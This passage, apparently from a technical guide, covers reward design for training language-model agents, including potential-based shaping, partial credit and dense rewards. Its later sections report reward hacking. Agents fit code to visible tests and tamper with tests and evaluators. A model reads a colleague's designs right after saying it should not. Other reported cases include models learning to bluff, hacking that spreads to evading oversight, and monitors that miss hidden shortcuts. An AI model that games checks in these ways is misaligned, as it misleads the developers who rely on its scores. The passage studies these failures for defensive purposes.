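$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

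Here $\gamma \le 1$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma=1$, the agent receives the increase in potential as reward when it makes progress and loses the same amount if it undoes that progress.

Over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

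Each potential in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the developer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every attempt, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the attempt began. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

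For the library bug, $\Phi$ could be the share of tests that pass. Say the library has ten tests, eight of them pass at the start, and $\gamma=1$.

| Attempt | Changes before the end | Change at the end | Total extra reward | Real reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the bug directly | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Breaks a test, fixes it again, then repairs the bug | −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
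| Gets nine tests to pass and stops | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Breaking a test and fixing it again earns nothing overall, and a repair is still worth exactly 1 more than a failure. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the individual rewards around such a loop may not add up to zero. But as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the discounted sum over the whole attempt still reduces to the same starting and ending terms for every policy, so no policy can gain by repeating the loop.

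The argument also works one decision at a time. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the effect of shaping on it:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

When nine of the ten tests pass, shaping lowers the value of every command the agent could write next by the same 0.9, so it doesn't change which command is best.

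Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward, even when tasks start with different shares of their tests passing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average starting potential.

### What the guarantee requires

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that in tasks that end, $\Phi$ must be zero in every final state. Suppose the developer forgets this in the ten-test example. A cautious agent that always gets nine tests to pass but never repairs the bug earns 0.1. A bolder agent rewrites the function, which repairs the bug 20% of the time, for a total of 1.2, and otherwise leaves all ten tests failing, for −0.8. Its average is −0.4, so training favors the cautious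 agent, which never succeeds. With $\Phi$ set to zero at the end, the cautious agent averages −0.8 and the bolder one −0.6, so training correctly favors the bolder agent.

The potential must also depend only on the state, not on how the agent got there, and the shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the rest of training. For attempts that could go on forever, $\Phi$ must be bounded. *A Unified Framework* adds that if a developer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, only this shaping formula is certain to preserve the best policy when adding rewards for moving between states, apart from rescaling the original reward or adding a constant to it.

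The potential does not have to be accurate, because the terms cancel whatever its values are, and it can even change during training. A bad potential can only slow learning down, so it is fairly safe to base the potential on a language model's judgement. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known systems in which a language model designs the rewards, do not use the potential form, so a bad reward function can change which policy is best. When a language model supplies the potential, the software has to store the model's score for each state and use the same score on entering and leaving that state, or the terms will not cancel.

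A more serious problem for agents trained with GRPO is that correct potential-based shaping doesn't change their advantages. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the shaping subtracts the same amount from each attempt's total. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, which has fallen by that amount too, so the shaping cancels out. If all eight attempts failed, all eight advantages are still zero. Potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm gives credit to individual steps, as PPO can with its network for predicting the expected score. The agent then receives +0.1 right after the edit that made a test pass, but the developer has to run the tests after every step.

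### Ranking the failures

GRPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed only if some failures score higher than others. No potential that satisfies the rules above can create this difference in scores, so the developer has to give up part of the guarantee.

*ELLA* (2021) keeps a useful part of it. Its agents follow instructions that break down into smaller ones, and they earn a bonus for completing each smaller instruction. If the attempt succeeds, the system subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, so a success scores the same as it would without them. If the attempt fails, the agent keeps the bonuses, but they are small enough that no failure can outscore an attempt by the best policy. In the library example, with at most 50 test runs per attempt and a repair worth 1, the bonus for each run would have to be less than 0.02.

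Yang and colleagues used a similar ordering when they trained a small model on Kaggle competitions. A Kaggle grader scores only a complete set of predictions, so a program that crashes while saving its results gets the same score as one that cannot load the data. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for five stages: importing the libraries, loading the data, building a predictive model, training it and running it on the test set.

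Before the agent's program runs, a second copy of the original model inserts print statements into it, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. Ordinary pattern matching then searches the program's output for these messages. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each message found adds 0.1. A program that produces a valid entry gets its real score from the grader, usually between −1 and 1.

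If each of the five stages counts once, the best failure scores −9.5, well below the usual range for valid entries. This large gap also affects how the agent chooses between a safe failure and a risky success. Suppose one program always crashes at the last stage and scores −9.5, and another scores 0.6 if it works and −10 if it doesn't. The risky program has the better average if it works more than about 5% of the time. If failures scored between 0 and 0.5 and successes scored 1, the risky program would have to work more than half the time.

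The ordering can break for competitions where a lower score is better. Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of those scores, so the untrained model's error of 11.48 on the chatbot-preference task would become −11.48, a lower reward than a crash receives. The gap also gives less protection under GRPO than under PPO, the algorithm they used, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight programs in a group failed but one got a single stage further than the rest, that program would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success in a group of eight.

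The weights of the copy that writes the print statements stay frozen during training. If the agent wrote the statements itself, it could earn credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything, and training would reinforce this. The agent may still be able to earn credit this way, because pattern matching on the output could also pick up messages that its own code prints. But a fake message would add only 0.1 to the reward for a failed attempt.

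Without partial credit, one model settled on a shortcut. The task was to pick out the words in a tweet that express its sentiment, and the grader measured the overlap between the chosen words and the correct ones with a formula, Jaccard similarity. The agent's program did no machine learning and used its own version of this formula to search each test tweet for the best phrase. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of loading the training data. A program that tried to load it usually crashed and got no credit, while the shortcut produced a valid entry.

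Partial credit helps by ranking programs that load the data and crash later above programs that crash at once. This gives training a path towards solutions that use the data. It does not penalise the shortcut, since any valid program gets its real score. In three example tasks, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Runs that never produced a valid entry were more common without it.

### Finding the steps that mattered

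Partial credit ranks whole attempts, so it does not solve the credit assignment problem. If an agent opens the right file and then writes a bad patch, training discourages both actions. Rewarding the first without rewarding the second requires some measure of how good the agent's position was after it opened the file.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, measure this by letting the agent finish the task several times from the same point. The agent makes a few short openings of a fixed number of steps. From each distinct point it reaches, it makes several continuations to the end of the task, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The value of a point $e$, written $\hat V(e)$, is the share of continuations from it that succeed. The credit for an opening that reached $e$ is

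$$A^{\mathrm L}(e)=\hat V(e)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e'}m(e')\,\hat V(e')$$

where $n$ is the number of openings and $m(e')$ is how many of them reached point $e'$. An opening gets positive credit if it led somewhere better than the average opening did.

Say the agent makes four openings on the library bug and four continuations from each point it reaches.

| Point reached | Openings | Successful continuations | Value | Credit for the opening |
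|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right file open | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.31 |
| Test file open | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Wrong file edited | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.44 |

A continuation gets credit by comparison with the others from the same point:

$$A^{\mathrm R}(e,j)=R_{e,j}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}R_{e,j'}$$

Here $R_{e,j}$ is the reward for continuation $j$ and $N$ is the number of continuations from each point. With the right file open, a successful continuation gets $1-2/3=+0.33$ and the failed one gets $0-1=-1$. Training joins each set of opening steps to one of its continuations at random. If training picks the failed continuation, it still encourages the agent to open the right file and discourages only the steps after that, whereas GRPO would discourage the whole attempt.

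The value plays the same role here as the potential did earlier, but the system measures it from real outcomes, whereas the share of tests passing is only a guess at how close the agent is to a repair. The method therefore needs no extra rewards that the agent could exploit.

This works only if some continuations succeed, so Du and colleagues start the agent a few steps before the end of a successful example attempt. When the agent reliably finishes from there, they move the starting point back a few steps, repeating this until it can solve most training tasks from the beginning. They then train on openings that the agent chooses itself from the real start, gradually lengthening them, so that it also learns to handle situations the examples never reached.

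Their results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model cover ALFWorld's text-based household chores and the simulated shop WebShop. Two other methods in the table are GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation across different attempts, and CRPS, which also starts attempts partway through a successful example.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| CRPS | 83.0% | 61.0% |
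| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 80.2% |

The comparison with CRPS is the most informative, since GRPO had no example attempts to learn from. It suggests that step-level credit helps beyond the benefit of easier starting points. But Du and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and their margins of error come from repeated tests of one trained model. The 3.4-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence, though the lead on WebShop is much larger.

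The method would be harder to use on real software than on the two benchmarks, which are light text simulations. For a bug repair, the system would have to save the whole sandbox at each branching point and restore it for every continuation. In the example above, four openings needed twelve continuations. The developer also needs a successful attempt at every training task, which is hardest to get where rewards are rarest.

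### Do agents need dense rewards?

A dense reward scores many intermediate steps or gives graded credit for the result, while a sparse one scores only complete success. Experiments comparing the two have led to conflicting conclusions.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report the strongest evidence for dense rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 90 programming tasks from SWE-Gym and tested it on 25 others. The model scored 4% before training, 4.2% after training with a reward only for passing the full test suite, and 22% after training with a reward equal to the share of tests passed.

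However, the SWE-Gym scores are also shares of tests passed, so the dense reward rewarded the model for exactly what the evaluation measured. The 22% doesn't show how many more bugs the model repaired. Chen, Wang and Qu warn in their survey that training and evaluation can share the same errors when they rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. The result does show that the model learned almost nothing from the sparse reward, as one would expect if it almost never passed a full suite.

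In text adventure games, where the measure was completing the task, the benefit depended on the algorithm. The untrained 7-billion-weight model solved 29%.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others as LOOP does, gained from both dense rewards. PPO gained from the densest reward, but with the intermediate one it did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers have to match the density of the reward to the algorithm. The results could also reflect unstable training, since there is no obvious reason for a moderate number of rewards to be worse than few or many.

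Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, ran a larger comparison on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. Software then checks that the itinerary makes sense, for example that it doesn't include an invented hotel, and that it meets the user's requirements, such as a budget. They first trained models of three sizes to imitate successful attempts, then trained them using GRPO, with groups of eight attempts and one of four rewards. The dense reward gave partial credit based on the share of checks passed. The semi-sparse reward gave credit only for passing all the checks in a category. The success-only reward required passing every check, and the staged reward moved from dense to success-only during training.

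| Model size (weights) | After imitation | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

They conclude that small models need staged rewards, that larger ones do better with a simple dense reward, and that rewarding success alone is insufficient. The table gives only weak support for this. At every model size, the success-only reward scores within 1.1 to 3.3 points of the best reward. With 1,000 test tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, and differences between training runs add to that. The largest model's fall from 62.8% to 57.0% is less likely to be due to chance, so staging may well be a poor choice at that size. But training with any of the four rewards improved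 the models far more than switching from one reward to another.

The dense reward may also have weakened the largest model outside travel planning. On seven sets of factual questions, its average accuracy fell from 41.9% after imitation to 36.7% with the dense reward, while the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to overly dense rewards. But the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, and the dense reward more than doubled the smallest model's accuracy, so density cannot fully explain the drop.

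Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards can suffice if the agent makes enough attempts. For a task it solves with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a chance $\tau$ of seeing at least one success is

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Training on AppWorld used groups of 32 attempts, and within about ten training steps every group included at least one success. Replacing the outcome reward with the share of tests passed lowered the final score by 1.8 points, from 79.5% to 77.7%. Reducing the group size from 32 attempts to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points.

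The large groups also made hard tasks useful. The LOOP experiment had left out AppWorld's hardest training tasks because they seemed to do harm, but with 32 attempts per task, leaving them out lowered the score by 6.0 points. The TravelPlanner study fits this explanation. It used groups of eight, and its 3-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% when trained only on hard tasks, compared with 49.9% when trained on a mixture.

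Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once, and they describe the 1.8-point difference as suggestive. The variant with groups of eight also used a quarter as many attempts in total, so part of its 16.4-point loss may come from less training. They did not test a dense reward with groups of eight, where partial credit should help most. Their result shows that dense rewards are unnecessary when successes are already common enough, but such rewards may still help a developer who can run only eight attempts per group.

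More attempts also take more compute. The AppWorld run took about 2,690 GPU-hours, roughly four times as many as the best LOOP run, though on a smaller model. For an 80% chance of at least one success, the formula gives about 160 attempts per task at a success rate of 1%, and about 1,600 at 0.1%. If the agent never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough. Even Pu and colleagues' bug-repair run distinguished between kinds of failure. It gave −0.2 to attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to patches that failed the tests. A group of eight failures could therefore still teach the model to submit a usable patch.

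Together, these experiments favour a plain outcome reward when the agent already succeeds in a few percent of attempts and the developer can pay for large groups of attempts. Imitation training or a mixture of easier tasks can often raise the agent to that success rate. The case for partial credit is stronger when the agent almost never fully succeeds, as in the Kaggle competitions, where errors in partial credit do less damage than having nothing to learn from. None of the evidence covers work that software cannot check, where more attempts do not help if nobody can tell which ones succeeded.

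### The bias towards quick solutions

Late rewards cause a different problem when some attempts take much longer than others. To keep hardware busy, many training systems run attempts on several machines and update the model as results arrive. Quick attempts then contribute more updates than slow ones, even if the slow ones are better.

Yang and colleagues estimate that a given program produces $\pi T/\Delta t$ results during training, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes it, $T$ is the length of the training period and $\Delta t$ is the program's running time. Suppose the model writes one of two programs with equal probability, and one takes 1 second to run while the other takes 100. In 1,000 seconds, the estimate gives 500 results from the quick program and 5 from the slow one. If both have the same advantage, the quick program has a hundred times as much influence on the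 weights.

To correct this, they multiply each update by the program's running time, so the quick program contributes $500\times1=500$ and the slow one $5\times100=500$. In practice they divide each running time by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

The estimate assumes that the two programs share the machine time equally. If a single machine drew programs at random and waited for each to finish, it would get about ten results of each kind in 1,000 seconds, and weighting by time would favour the slow program a hundredfold. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, because they update before some slow programs finish and stop others at a time limit. Weighting cannot recover anything from programs that never finish. It also makes training noisier, because a few slow results have most of the influence, and it increases the penalty for a slow program that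 fails.

Yang and colleagues saw the bias clearly on the Kaggle task of predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. Without weighting, the agent settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. With weighting, it found slower and better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Weighting only partly corrected the bias, because average running times still tended to fall during training.

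### Lengthening the time limit

Some tasks take too long for the agent to finish each attempt during training. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take more than 12 hours. They stopped every attempt after two hours in the first stage of training, four hours in the second and six in the third. A model scored the unfinished code against a rubric to determine the reward, so incomplete attempts could earn credit.

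On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, imitation training on long attempts raised the average score from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage, so most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to the longer limits. But each stage also added training, and they did not compare the result with a run that used a six-hour limit throughout. The gradual schedule may help mainly by saving time in the early stages, when the agent can still learn plenty from the first two hours of work.

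A limit that is too short can prevent learning. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming experiment, an agent limited to ten tool calls scored 3% both before and after training, while one with 40 calls and more room for text rose from 4% to 22%. Time limits also bring back the bias towards quick work, since the agent gets no reward for an experiment that would have succeeded after the cutoff. Before reinforcement learning, the KLong model spent an average of 8.9 hours on a paper, so even the longest training limit would have cut many of its attempts short.

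## Reward hacking during agent training

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a gap between the score and the task the developer intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as the problem of models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward" during training. When a time limit that is too short skews the reward towards quick work, the agent still has to do some real work to earn it, but an agent that hacks the reward may not have to do any.

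### What counts as a hack

Suppose four agents attempt the library bug and none of them repairs it properly. One writes a real repair but overlooks a rare case that the tests don't cover. One misunderstands the bug report and corrects the documentation instead of the function. One lacks the skill and submits a patch that fails. Only the last agent hacks the reward, by making the function recognise the inputs in the tests and return the expected outputs.

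Code that mishandles a rare case by mistake gets the same reward as code fitted to the tests if both pass, so GRPO reinforces both. Adding a test for the rare case would catch the mistake, but an agent that fits its code to the tests can also fit it to any new test it can see.

Reward hacking can even produce a correct patch. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special kind of false positive, in which the problem is how the agent passed. If an agent finds the official fix online and copies it, the bug is fixed, but training has rewarded the agent for searching for answers when the developer wanted it to practice repairing bugs.

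When an agent appears to hack its reward, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that it misunderstood the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses programming problems in which one test expects a wrong value, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions forbid bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it cannot complete the task, so an agent that makes the faulty test pass has broken an explicit rule.

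*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies more on common sense. In one of its tasks, an agent must design a protein so that a manager can assess the agent's abilities, and a leftover log reveals where a colleague's designs are. Noticing the log doesn't count as cheating, but reading the designs does. Claude Opus 5 clearly understood this. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next command.

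Most cases are less clear, and asking the agent doesn't settle them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood.

Reward-seeking is a narrower term than reward hacking. It describes a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, whereas an agent can hack a reward without knowing that a grader exists. OpenAI reports that at some points in training, several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

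The best-known example is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained this as a fault in reward shaping, because the points for targets did not have the potential-based form and so changed which policy was best.

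### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the one the developer really cares about. Skalse and colleagues worked out when a proxy is completely safe to optimise, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let $J_1(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s average true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

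$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A reward function that gives every policy the same average reward is unhackable, but it is trivial because an agent can't learn anything from it.

Their main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

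To see why, suppose the best policy scores 1 on both the true reward and the tests, and the worst scores 0 on both. Another agent averages 0.6 on the true reward but 0.8 on the tests. A second agent picks at random before each attempt, following the best policy 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time, so it averages 0.7 on both measures. The second agent is better by the true reward but worse by the tests. The same construction works for any policy that the tests overrate or underrate, so tests that never reverse the true ranking would have to agree with the true reward on every policy. The full theorem extends this to agents that make a fresh random choice at every step.

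Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the result still holds for the set of all policies that score within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

If an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, and those policies are varied enough, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition on variety, which was too weak because it required only two policies that behave differently. If there are exactly two policies and one is truly better, a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that scores them equally is trivial.

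To prove that such a proxy exists, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The resulting proxy rates some policies as equal when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order. Developers cannot use this method in practice because it starts from the true reward.

The theorem may not apply directly to language models. A model has billions of weights but far more possible contexts, so it can represent only a small subset of all policies, and that subset probably contains no open set. Some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies and others don't, and Skalse and colleagues give no general rule for telling which. They also assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

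Their definition is also very strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if it underrates even one excellent policy that training would never find, such as one that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with this one, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if

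$$J_1(\pi_2^*)<J_1(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_2^*$ is the policy that maximises the proxy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, for example the model before training. Under this definition, a test suite that accepts a few fake repairs can still be good enough, if maximising its score leaves the agent better at real repairs than it was at the start. This is closer to what a developer needs to know.

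### When a shortcut pays better than the work

Whether training teaches a hack depends partly on how much reward honest work earns. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a task in which a model reads a Python function and says either that it is correct or that it has a bug. If the model reports a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and software checks that input. Tests cannot prove a function correct, so the model always earns a reward for answering "correct", even when the function has a bug.

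Let $b$ be the payment for saying "correct", $r$ the payment for a valid failing input, and $p$ the share of the model's proposed inputs that are valid. On a buggy function, the bluff earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so training should favour honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

One of the models had a $p$ of 0.735, meaning that nearly three-quarters of its honest attempts succeeded. If a valid input and a bluff both earn a reward of 1, honest attempts average only 0.735, so training should teach the model to bluff. To prevent this, the reward for a valid input must be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

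Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two coding models, four versions of a logic task, and maths problems where the model could say "I don't know". Most runs that started with the ratio well below 1 ended up bluffing almost all the time, while no run that started above 1 did.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. Training makes honest attempts more successful, which raises $p$, but it also makes them rarer. To isolate the effect of improvement, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker became less honest and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. All four models in the control collapsed into bluffing.

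The simple rule leaves out the functions that really are correct. Saying "correct" is the right answer there, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to say it about buggy functions too. The fuller condition is

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ gives more weight to the cases on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct functions. This pull is strong early in training and fades later, so models just above the threshold first became less honest, on code almost never reporting bugs, and then recovered.

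Rewarding honest answers much more heavily creates the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct. Starting with a large reward for honesty and reducing it once the model had improved worked better. On the harder logic task, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the ratio was lowered, while models trained at that lower ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

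The models were small and gave single answers, and the researchers left the loophole open on purpose. When they rewarded only answers that the checker could confirm, the logic models stayed at least 90% honest. Still, the rule gives a plausible reason to expect more hacking on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) found that frontier agents tended to hack more on harder command-line tasks.

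### Penalising shortcuts in a coding agent

The Qwen Team studied shortcuts in real bug-repair training. It had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed the tests.

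| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

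Five of the seven behaviours were associated with lower success rates, which the Qwen Team takes as a sign that securing the environment had removed much of their benefit. Another explanation is that agents tamper with tests when they are stuck, so the attempts with tampering include more of the hard tasks. The table combines different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. A shortcut that raises the pass rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40% would look harmful in this table but still receive positive advantages in training.

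Attempts that retrieved the existing solution had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average. The correlation between retrieving the solution and passing is weak (0.054, where 1 would be perfect), partly because so few attempts did it. But training can make a rare behaviour common if it increases the reward.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use, opened files and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns. When it finds a match, the training system penalises the attempt. A language-model agent periodically reviews recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

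The team then compared models trained with and without the penalty. A pass is clean if it did not trigger the monitor, and the ordinary test score is the sum of clean and shortcut passes.

| Benchmark | Penalty | Clean passes | Shortcut passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | yes | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
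| SWE-bench Multilingual | yes | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | yes | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |
| Average | no | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Average | yes | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The penalty lowered the ordinary test score on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts. Without the penalty, clean passes fell sharply late in training, while the ordinary score could stay high.

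Clean passes rose by 20 points because far more attempts were clean, not because the model became that much better at repairing bugs. Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, about 65% passed without the penalty and 61% with it. In the unpenalised run, some attempts that used shortcuts might have succeeded without them, but they count as failures in the clean score.

### What the monitor would miss

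The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measure of success. Training pushed the agent away from anything that triggered the monitor, so the measured rate of shortcuts would fall whether the agent stopped taking them or switched to ones that were not on the list.

A monitor that looks for suspicious actions would probably miss a fix the model remembers from its earlier training, because the agent doesn't need to look it up. It could also miss code that handles the test inputs specially but looks like ordinary logic. The regular reviews help with new shortcuts only if the reviewing model recognises them.

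*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows this kind of failure in six toy tasks with a small model (135 million weights). The model could earn extra reward through a hack that a monitor detected in some responses but not in others. Penalties failed to suppress the hack where the monitor missed it. The researchers tuned the tasks to produce this failure, so the result shows only that it is possible.

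The fall in Qwen-Turbo's ordinary test score suggests that much of the improvement was real. If the agent had switched to equally effective hidden shortcuts, its score would probably have stayed near 69%. A better check would be to have people, or a second monitor not used in training, inspect a sample of the clean passes.

Detecting reward hacking takes a lot of work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of finding suspicious attempts by OpenAI's o3: looking for unusually high scores, and asking another model to review the outputs. Both raised many false alarms. Looking only at high scores also missed most of the hacking, because many attempts to hack failed.

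### Does the habit spread?

Several experiments suggest that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, which makes it more worrying. Phan and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence that models that learn simple ways of gaming a task can go on to tamper with the reward. According to *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), *School of Reward Hacks* found that training a model on examples of reward hacking can cause other kinds of misbehaviour.

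*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether mild hacking leads to worse hacking. Models trained to imitate low-harm examples also hacked in tasks where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the models may have suspected they were being tested, which could have affected the result.

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to study the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) borrows parts of its method from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, including hints in the prompt about the available loopholes. Its training environment has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the model can pass by avoiding the checks or supplying the expected outputs directly. A control model trains in a version without the loopholes, which helps separate the effect of learning to hack from the effect of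 reinforcement learning in general.

To test a possible defence, the researchers also trained the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that training the model to treat hacking as acceptable would keep hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, but it did not. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a more direct method, inoculation prompting, in which researchers state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable and even helpful in this case.

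Qi and colleagues found more serious behaviour in a 2026 study. According to Phan and colleagues' account of the study, agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments later attacked third-party systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards.

The researchers built these environments to be exploited. When the prompt describes the loopholes and the model cannot succeed honestly, almost any successful training will teach hacking. A developer who fixes loopholes as they appear may reward hacking too rarely for it to spread. The experiments therefore show what can happen when training reliably rewards hacking, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

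Ordinary training can also reward a lot of hacking. The Qwen Team built its tasks from real software projects and had already tried to remove the leaks, yet shortcuts accounted for about 40% of the passes by the model trained without a penalty. The team's scores cover only programming, so they don't show whether that model became worse in other ways.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* presents evidence of this from 17 experiments on 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The weights stayed the same, so this effect is separate from that of reinforcement learning, but training agents together could reinforce the copied behaviour.

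### How often current agents cheat

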